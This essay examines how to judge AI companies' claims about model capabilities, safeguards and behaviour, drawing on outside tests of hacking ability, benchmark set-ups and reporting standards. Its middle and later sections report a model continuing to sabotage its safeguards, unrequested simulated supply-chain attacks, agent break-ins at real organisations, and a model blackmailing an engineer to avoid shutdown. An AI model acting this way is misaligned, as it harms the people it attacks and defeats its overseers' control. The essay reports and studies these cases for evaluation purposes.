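In his June post, Schneier called it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. The best-known evidence for this view comes from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, extracted the code containing two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight cheap models. All eight found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, including one model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text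 that models process). The flaw in OpenBSD was harder to find; only one model explained it fully, and another described the code as sound.

After Fort published his results, a reader tried one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the faulty code every time, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs. Detecting a flaw is much less impressive when the model would also have reported one in sound code. At these rates, a model checking a program with 1,000 functions (small units of code), one of them faulty, would flag the faulty function and 666 sound ones. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since repaired code looks a lot like the faulty original. One of the six models raised no false alarms.

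Fort says his experiments don't show cheap models finding and exploiting these flaws on their own. He concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE would profit if customers believed this, but Fort published the full transcripts, so readers can check his tests.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, another security company, reports asking five models to search the whole files containing the same two flaws. None gave a fully correct answer in 80 runs. When Semgrep showed them only the faulty function, the three leading commercial models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, but Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD flaw only once in eight runs. Semgrep argues that AISLE's prompts practically described how the flaws worked.

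Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* used software that split the code into chunks and had the models review each one. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it in all three, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Opus 4.6 therefore found the flaw in none of eight runs, one of eight, or three of three, depending on how people had prepared the code.

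Running a model only a few times can also make it look weaker than it is, because it may find a flaw in several hundred runs that it misses in eight. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, though it spread the runs over many files. None of these three companies reported running Mythos Preview on the same test as the public models, so their results can't show how much better it was than those models.

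Xint's white paper *You Don't Need Mythos* says the company's commercial scanner found every flaw that Anthropic had highlighted and twelve new ones. The new flaws are better evidence of the scanner's ability, because nobody could have directed the scanner to them. But this is also a seller's claim about its own product.

These companies mostly tested whether models could find vulnerabilities. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, however, that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks. Fort asked the models he tested to reason about exploits, but nobody ran the exploits they proposed.

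Epoch AI examined the public evidence on both abilities. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit writing, so Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploit writing.

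The index is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Epoch AI says much of the lead comes from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The fourth is the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. A company is more likely to pay for tests of something its model does well, though Anthropic's support doesn't make the benchmarks unfair.

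Epoch AI was less sure about finding vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities made public at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

Mythos did poorly in later tests on a different kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports on a search for website flaws that let one user reach another's data. Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws that people had confirmed. Among 17 configurations, it ranked fifth for the share of its reports that were correct and fifteenth for the share of real flaws it found. However, Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once,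 and it scored those results with a different method. Semgrep also found that another model's score varied by a factor of 6.5 depending on the software around it, so the low ranking may reflect Anthropic's product more than the model.

In April, Mythos Preview was probably unusually good at writing exploits, but its ability to find flaws was much less unusual. Anthropic never expected the model's lead to last, and wrote in May that many companies would soon have similar models.

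### Does it work against well-defended targets?

The AI Security Institute's test networks had no staff watching for intruders and no software to stop them. The institute did not penalize Mythos Preview for setting off alarms, and it gave the model network access at the start. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

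Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview wrote exploits that got past the protections built into browsers and operating systems, including sandboxes. They withheld the details of the browser attacks because nobody had fixed the flaws yet. Even if all the exploits work, a company may still notice the intruder and shut it out. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations. This suggests that models can get past real defences, but three cases are weak evidence when it is unclear how well those organisations were protecting themselves.

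Some people took Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as further evidence that it was dangerous. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report in which several people with knowledge of the matter said the company was waiting until it had enough computing power to serve customers. If they were right, Anthropic gave up less by holding the model back than it seemed to. The company could easily have been concerned about both the danger and the shortage of computing power.

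### Cases where outsiders found more danger

Outside checks sometimes make a model look stronger. METR's earlier test of Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave a research-engineering score more than twice as high as Anthropic's. The AI Security Institute's second test of Mythos had more worrying results than its first because it used a stronger version of the model.

Outside testers also found worrying behaviour in Mythos Preview that its average results would not have revealed. In its system card, Anthropic calls the model "exceptionally well aligned in its average-case behavior". But when outside evaluators gave it a record that appeared to show it already sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Andon Labs, another outside tester, told earlier versions of Mythos Preview to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting, and they acted more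 aggressively than Opus 4.6. Both tests used artificial situations, so they don't show how often the model would behave badly in ordinary use.

Anthropic published these findings itself. It also admitted that it hadn't known how risky earlier versions were when it first let its staff use them. Its automated tests rarely reproduced the long sessions on networked computers in which the problems occurred.

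The AI Security Institute found something similar in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task by tampering with software those targets relied on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The attacks were simulated, and the filters would have been on for customers. OpenAI had already announced that Astra had reached its "critical" level for hacking ability, but that label describes what a model can do when asked.

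### Test set-ups and claims about general ability

OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve completely. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the task. Both scores are genuine, but OpenAI's claim is true only of the second set-up, and the foundation uses the first to compare companies. An assessor worried about misuse may care more about the 99.9%, because an attacker would choose whichever software worked better.

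In June 2026, METR published three figures for the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete and warned that they were not robust.

Claims that AI can do AI research are harder to assess. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. The agents' engineering work is consistent with Anthropic's statement that Claude writes most of the company's code. The rejections give some reason to doubt larger claims about AI taking over research, though two papers are a very small sample.

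### What outsiders could not measure in Claude Fable 5

Outside testers sometimes can't tell which model they are testing. Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with filters that screened each request for subjects such as biology and hacking. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, Anthropic's own apps passed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log. Developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal unless they chose the weaker model as a substitute.

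The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 had correctly answered more than a third of the questions.

Neither score measures what the unfiltered model could do, and Anthropic hadn't released that model to the public. But Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and hacking questions. This supports Anthropic's claim that the filters block a lot, though Vals AI wasn't trying to trick them. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation wanted to keep its puzzles secret.

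### The results together

The table lists the main cases. "Overstated" means the company claimed more than the check supported, and "understated" means the check found more than the company had reported.

| Claim | Checker | Result | Direction of error | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview can carry out attacks by itself | AI Security Institute | Finished a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version in 6 of 10 | None found for undefended networks | Capability |
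| Mythos Preview is a leap in finding flaws | Fort; Semgrep; Epoch AI | Other models found showcased flaws with help, but mostly failed on whole files | Unclear, possibly overstated | Capability |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in writing exploits | Epoch AI | About seven months ahead of trend | None found | Capability |
| Mythos Preview wrote 181 Firefox exploits | Anthropic itself | Full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4% without two flaws | Overstated if read as 181 different attacks | Capability |
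| Reviewers agreed with 89% of severity ratings | Firms hired by Anthropic | Confirmed 62.4% of high or critical ratings in a larger sample | Probably overstated | Capability |
| Mythos Preview is very well aligned on average | Outside evaluators, in Anthropic's system card | More than twice as likely as earlier models to continue sabotage | Understated for unusual situations | Tendency |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on research engineering | METR | 0.51 | Understated | Capability |
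| GPT-6 Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize Foundation | 62.7% or 99.9% | Overstated on the standard set-up | Capability |
| GPT-6 Astra has critical hacking ability | AI Security Institute | Unrequested simulated attacks in 29.2% of runs | A further danger that the claim doesn't cover | Tendency |
| Fable 5's filters block dangerous requests | Vals AI | Refused nearly all biology and hacking questions | None found, but a weak test | Safeguards |

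The table has no row for harm already done, because that has come to light through incidents more than through tests.

### Why the table can't give an average bias

Counting the rows doesn't establish that companies exaggerate capability and understate bad behaviour, because outsiders don't choose claims at random. Suppose companies make 100 claims, of which 20 are overstated, 20 understated and 60 accurate. If outsiders check half of the overstated claims and a tenth of the understated ones, they will find ten exaggerations and two understatements, although the two errors are equally common.

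Selection could plausibly skew these results in either direction. Rivals may set out to disprove a famous boast, while nobody may think to check for a danger the company hasn't mentioned. But a government institute that looks for danger is more likely to report what it finds than what it doesn't. Six of the ten rows also concern Mythos Preview, and there is no common scale for comparing a missing false-alarm rate with a higher rate of sabotage.

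The checkers have interests too. AISLE, Vidoc and Xint compete for customers who might otherwise wait for Mythos, so they gain if people think Mythos is nothing special. Semgrep has a similar interest but hasn't always followed it. In April, Semgrep's *Mythos* called the model "a significant advance" that other available models couldn't easily match, and noted that this had consequences for Semgrep's own product. Anthropic's partners have the opposite interest, since a company that criticises Anthropic might lose early access to its next model. These interests don't make a test wrong, but a finding that goes against the tester's interest deserves extra weight, such as a rival's finding that Mythos is good at something or a partner's that it isn't.

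Access also affects which errors outsiders can find. They can disprove an exaggerated claim about a public product by buying an account, but they need the developer's cooperation to discover that an unreleased model is more dangerous than its system card suggests. The AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview and still appears to have begun with the weaker version.

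## How assessors should read company claims

An assessor reading a system card has to decide how much each statement should change her estimate of the danger, and she can do this without deciding whether the company is honest. An honest company's warning can be nearly uninformative if the company gives the same warning about every model, and she can learn something from a self-serving claim if outsiders would soon expose a false one.

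The likelihood ratio can measure this for a statement, just as it does for a resignation or a pause.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company then announces that it "cannot rule out" this ability. She thinks the company would say this 90% of the time if the model had the ability. Her estimate is 40% if the model didn't, because the company might be cautious, have used a weak test or like the publicity.

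Out of 100 such models, 20 would have the ability, and the company would give the warning for 18 of them. It would also give the warning for 32 of the 80 harmless models. The warning would be right in 18 of 50 cases, so it raises the chance that a model has the ability from 20% to 36%.

The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. The assessor converts her estimate into odds (the chance that the model has the ability divided by the chance that it doesn't) and multiplies them by 2.25.

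| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 20% |
| The company's statement | 0.25 × 2.25 = 0.5625 | 36% |
| Three company documents, wrongly treated as independent | 0.25 × 2.25³ ≈ 2.85 | 74% |
| The company's statement and one outside check with a ratio of 8 | 0.5625 × 8 = 4.5 | 82% |

The assessor might find the same warning in the system card, a blog post and a letter to a parliament. If the company based all three on the same tests, the second and third add almost nothing, and her estimate should stay at about 36%. An outside check adds much more if its result is eight times as likely for a model with the ability as for one without it.

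She can treat reassurance in the same way. With these numbers, the company would say it had ruled the ability out for 2 of the 20 dangerous models and 48 of the 80 harmless ones, so its reassurance would lower the chance that a model is dangerous to 2 / 50, or 4%. If its tests were so weak that it gave this reassurance for 12 of the 20 dangerous models, the chance would be 12 / 60, or 20%, the same as before the reassurance.

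Nobody knows the true inputs for a real company, but assessors can learn something from its habits. If a company warns of dangerous biological abilities with every release, the warning doesn't help an assessor distinguish between its models, even if it is always true.

### Ask whom the statement is for

Companies word their claims for the people they need to satisfy. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Assessors could easily mistake this length for a confession or a boast.

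The law requires companies going public to list their risks, and an investor who has read a warning will find it harder to sue later. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that these lists are often sprawling. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's filing played down the danger and tried to make the company sound normal. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing told the public little about the risks to people other than investors.

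Knowing the audience helps explain why a company chose certain words, but it doesn't show whether they are true. It may not even show whether the company is overstating or understating the risk. Anthropic presented its listing to investors as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An investor who accepts that argument could see the danger as a reason to buy shares.

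### Give more weight to admissions that hurt the company

A *statement against interest* is a claim that harms the speaker's standing with its most important audience. Companies have little reason to make such a claim if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is usually high. For example, Anthropic published its second Firefox test, which let critics show that nearly all of the 181 successful attacks depended on two flaws.

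An admission that a model is dangerous may please investors. An admission that a safeguard failed is usually more convincing, because it pleases nobody.

A general admission is weak evidence because it does the company little harm and any developer could make it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors that people might get around its safeguards, or that the safeguards might become outdated or be switched off by accident. OpenAI's admission that its staff traced an alert on 27 June and let the test continue is much stronger evidence, because it concerns a particular decision that a lawyer could use against the company. The assessor should still check whether outsiders already knew or were about to find out, since the company would then lose less by admitting it.

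### Treat a demonstrated ability as a minimum

A capability test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, so an assessor should give a success more weight than a failure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes hacking tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute capped the number of tokens a model could use. The institute's researchers said that without the cap, success rates would be so high that they could not reliably estimate how long a task the models could complete.

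Companies also allow different numbers of attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared the test methods developers had reported. For hacking puzzles, Anthropic counted a success if the model solved the puzzle within 30 attempts, while OpenAI allowed 12. A model with a 5% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt would have a 79% chance of passing under Anthropic's rule and 46% under OpenAI's.

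*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that established evaluation methods can't give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks.

A high score is a minimum estimate of ability only for the system that was tested. OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The public version scored around 10% when Epoch AI tested it the following April, so 25% was not a minimum for the product on sale. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the higher score probably came from a version with more computing power, and OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

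### Compare what is missing with what the company should have tested

An assessor can look at a company's safety policy, its earlier system cards and what its competitors publish to judge whether the company's silence is likely to hide a result.

Omissions can make a model's capabilities harder to judge. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, compared the model's chemistry and biology scores with those of other Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added expert scores from other publications. Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. On one test, the experts had answered a harder version, which favoured Gemini in the comparison. Even so, the original chart gave readers no way to see that Gemini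 was performing at about the level of an expert, only that it had improved.

Other gaps exist only because the company didn't run a test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic focused on biological risks when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran no evaluations for chemical risk. An assessor shouldn't assume from this that Anthropic was hiding a bad chemistry result or that the model is safe in chemistry, so her estimate of the chemical risk should stay roughly where it was.

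A model's popularity is a poor guide to what its developer will disclose. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. About 75% had sections on safety, though these often contained only general disclaimers. The number of safety-related keywords varied by developer and had almost no relation to a model's download count.

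Assessors therefore often learn most by comparing a report with the same developer's previous one. If a company drops a test it used to publish, assessors should ask why. There may be a good reason, such as that every new model gets nearly full marks.

### Keep abilities, behaviour, safeguards and harm apart

A model can have a dangerous ability without anyone coming to harm, because the model rarely uses it, a filter blocks it or criminals face other obstacles. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically marked question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These tests make it easy to compare models, but a high score is weak evidence that an amateur could produce a weapon with the model's help.

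Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a paper from the biosecurity testing organisation SecureBio, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology requests rose by almost 30% during the three months in which SecureBio was finishing its test. SecureBio attributed the rise to refusals that Google had added to the *API*, the connection through which developers use the model. Someone who stole the model could run it without those refusals. A claim about safeguards should therefore include a date and the name of the product it covers.

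Outsiders can't always separate a model from its safeguards, as Vals AI found with Claude Fable 5.

### Trace repeated claims to their source

A claim can look well supported because many people repeat it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that models such as Claude Mythos are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own, citing only Anthropic. The UN panel reported two CyberGym scores without naming the testers, and Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* presents the same figures as results that Anthropic released. An assessor who saw these claims in two international documents and in Anthropic's announcements might think that three parties had examined the model.

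A company may also repeat a claim in a more formal document. Anthropic said that in September 2025 it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets. It repeated the claim in its stock market filing, according to NDTV Profit. This may make the claim slightly more credible, because Anthropic has a stronger legal reason to be accurate in a filing than in a blog post, but the filing is not independent evidence.

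Outside organisations sometimes depend on company accounts too. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR's collection of cases in which AI agents overstepped their instructions comes partly from system cards and from incidents that companies reported privately to METR.

Sceptics can also mistake one experiment for two independent findings. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, listed several findings that cheap models could match Mythos. One came from the head of Hugging Face and another from Stanislav Fort. A reader pointed out in the comments that the head of Hugging Face had been quoting Fort's experiment.

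A poorly sourced claim can still be true. The AI Security Institute had tested how well Mythos Preview could attack networks by itself, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* could have cited independent evidence for its claim.

### A reassuring statement and an alarming one

The two statements below are invented, but both are based on real cases. The first is reassuring:

> "The new model did no better than its predecessor on our virology test. It remains below our danger threshold, and our filters block harmful requests."

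The assessor should first ask whether the test could have detected an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test with one right answer per question. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version that required them to find every right answer. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version had probably hidden the improvement. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published its report, so OpenAI wasn't necessarily trying to mislead readers by using the easier one.

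The assessor should then ask what score would have put the model above the threshold, and leave the filters out of her estimate of the model's ability. Suppose she starts with a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and thinks the company would make this statement for 30% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones. Her estimate falls to about 9%. If the company had used the harder test and an outsider had confirmed that its testers tried hard, perhaps only 5% of dangerous models would get such a statement. Her estimate would then fall from 20% to about 1.5%.

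The second statement is alarming:

> "During testing, our model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to stop him from shutting it down."

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave several models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed he was having an affair and planned to deactivate the model. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and tried repeatedly to get it. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said they closed off the model's other options. For example, if it tried to email the chief executive, they added a line saying he was on a plane. Lynch also said the model could always have accepted being replaced.

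The experiment shows that the model can blackmail someone when it has few other options. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary use. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that blackmail would be a real problem in ordinary use. Researchers this determined might get the result from 95% of models with that problem and 80% of models without it. The result would then raise her estimate only to about 23%.

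Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, said they had made it very clear that this was a stress test. Much of the exaggeration therefore came from people who repeated the result without mentioning the test conditions. Researchers at the AI Security Institute criticised many similar experiments, though not all, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence of how models tend to behave, because nobody designed those tests to produce break-ins at real companies.

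### What a good test report should contain

An assessor can apply these rules only if the company publishes enough detail. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, with 28 criteria in six groups. They developed it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

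| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would show that the ability is present or absent, and a sample question |
| Construction and marking | The number and format of the questions, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | The version of the model, the safeguards in place and the methods used to get its best performance |
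| Performance | The scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How qualified people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any serious disagreements |

A developer gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. It can leave out dangerous or secret details without losing points if it shows them to an independent party that publicly vouches for them.

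Some of the criteria protect against exaggerated risk. If a company gives human experts too little time or no reason to try hard, they will do badly and the model will look more dangerous than it is. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to report how long the experts had and what motivated them. They also warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe, since a company could get full marks for accurately describing a bad test.

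Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, which left 23 to compare. Of these, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one company, including eight that at least one company met fully. No company met the other seven, even partly. None gave a sample question, described its elicitation in full, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

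Individual tests scored lower than this combined total. Counting criteria that were only partly met, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria on any test of Opus 4, and Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 on any test of Gemini. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test of o3 and 8 of 22 on another.

These reports came out before the standard did, so the companies couldn't have been trying to meet it. The three researchers had also helped write the standard, though they sent their marks to the companies for comment before finalising them. They thought reporting had generally become more detailed over time. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the leading developers had published fuller safety policies as American and European deadlines approached. But some policies still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement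 of who makes decisions.

A standard for biology tests doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Delaney and colleagues wrote a separate guide for those models, in which developers describe their safeguards and the risks that remain.

### Should assessors ignore what companies say?

Newport would go further than any of these rules, because he thinks people should "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until someone independent has verified them. This would protect assessors from a good deal of salesmanship and give companies a reason to grant outsiders access.

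Evidence from medicine gives assessors some reason to distrust company claims. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* cites several studies in which trials funded by drug companies reached favourable conclusions more often than other trials. Internal documents made public through lawsuits also showed companies reporting favourable results selectively.

But ignoring a statement means treating its likelihood ratio as 1, which is itself a judgement about the evidence. In the worked example, an assessor who ignored the company would put every model at 20%, when the correct figures were 36% for models with a warning and 4% for models with a reassurance. Her average would be right, but she could not tell the two groups apart.

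Ignoring only one kind of statement is worse. If she dismissed warnings as marketing but accepted reassurances, her estimate would stay at 20% for half the models and fall to 4% for the other half. Her average would be 12%, below the true 20%. If she accepted warnings and dismissed reassurances, her average would be 28%. Critics who are sure which way companies lean could easily make one of these mistakes while thinking they are being careful.

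Waiting for verification is also a problem when outsiders can't see the evidence. Only Anthropic could search its own test runs for break-ins, so an assessor who refused to consider the result until someone repeated the search might have waited indefinitely, relying on an estimate she had made before she knew about the break-ins. Because models keep improving, an old estimate of their abilities will usually be too low. Ignoring claims about safeguards tends to make her overestimate the risk, since she would have to assume that the filters don't work.

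Discounting all company-funded evidence equally can be a mistake, as a study of doctors shows. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) showed doctors summaries of drug trials that differed in rigour and funding. The 269 who replied could tell strong trials from weak ones. But they said they would be 32% less likely to prescribe a drug from an industry-funded trial than one from a trial with no funding disclosure, according to MDedge. They discounted strong and weak industry-funded trials about equally, even though a strong design leaves a company less room to distort the result.

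Other readers may be too trusting. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, an experiment with Dutch psychiatrists, disclosing that a company had paid for a trial did not clearly change how reliable the psychiatrists thought the trial was.

Epoch AI compared published scores for eight developers' models with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. None of the differences was statistically significant. The seven scores that came from the developers themselves were on average 1.1 percentage points higher than Epoch AI's, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

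This is a fairly weak test for exaggeration. With a typical margin of error, a company could have added about 5 points to its score before the difference became significant. Anyone with access to a public model can also repeat the test, so companies would be foolish to cheat on it. In another case, Anthropic claimed 65% on the same questions for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured about 55%. Epoch AI thought different test settings explained the gap.

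How much assessors discount a company's claim should depend on how easily outsiders could expose it if it were false. They should discount a score for a public model only slightly, but heavily discount an unexplained claim about an unreleased model or its security. Newport used Anthropic's CyberGym scores to argue that Mythos was only an incremental improvement, although he advised readers to treat such scores skeptically.

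Assessors could discount company claims much less if outsiders had better access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of disclosure to outside evaluators. At the lowest, a company only makes assertions about its internal tests. At the middle, it explains its methods, sample sizes and uncertainty. At the highest, it shares full internal reports and the results of tests on its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors use such confidential material to verify companies' safety claims. An assessor could then rely on the auditor's findings without seeing the material, as long as the company couldn't choose a lenient auditor.
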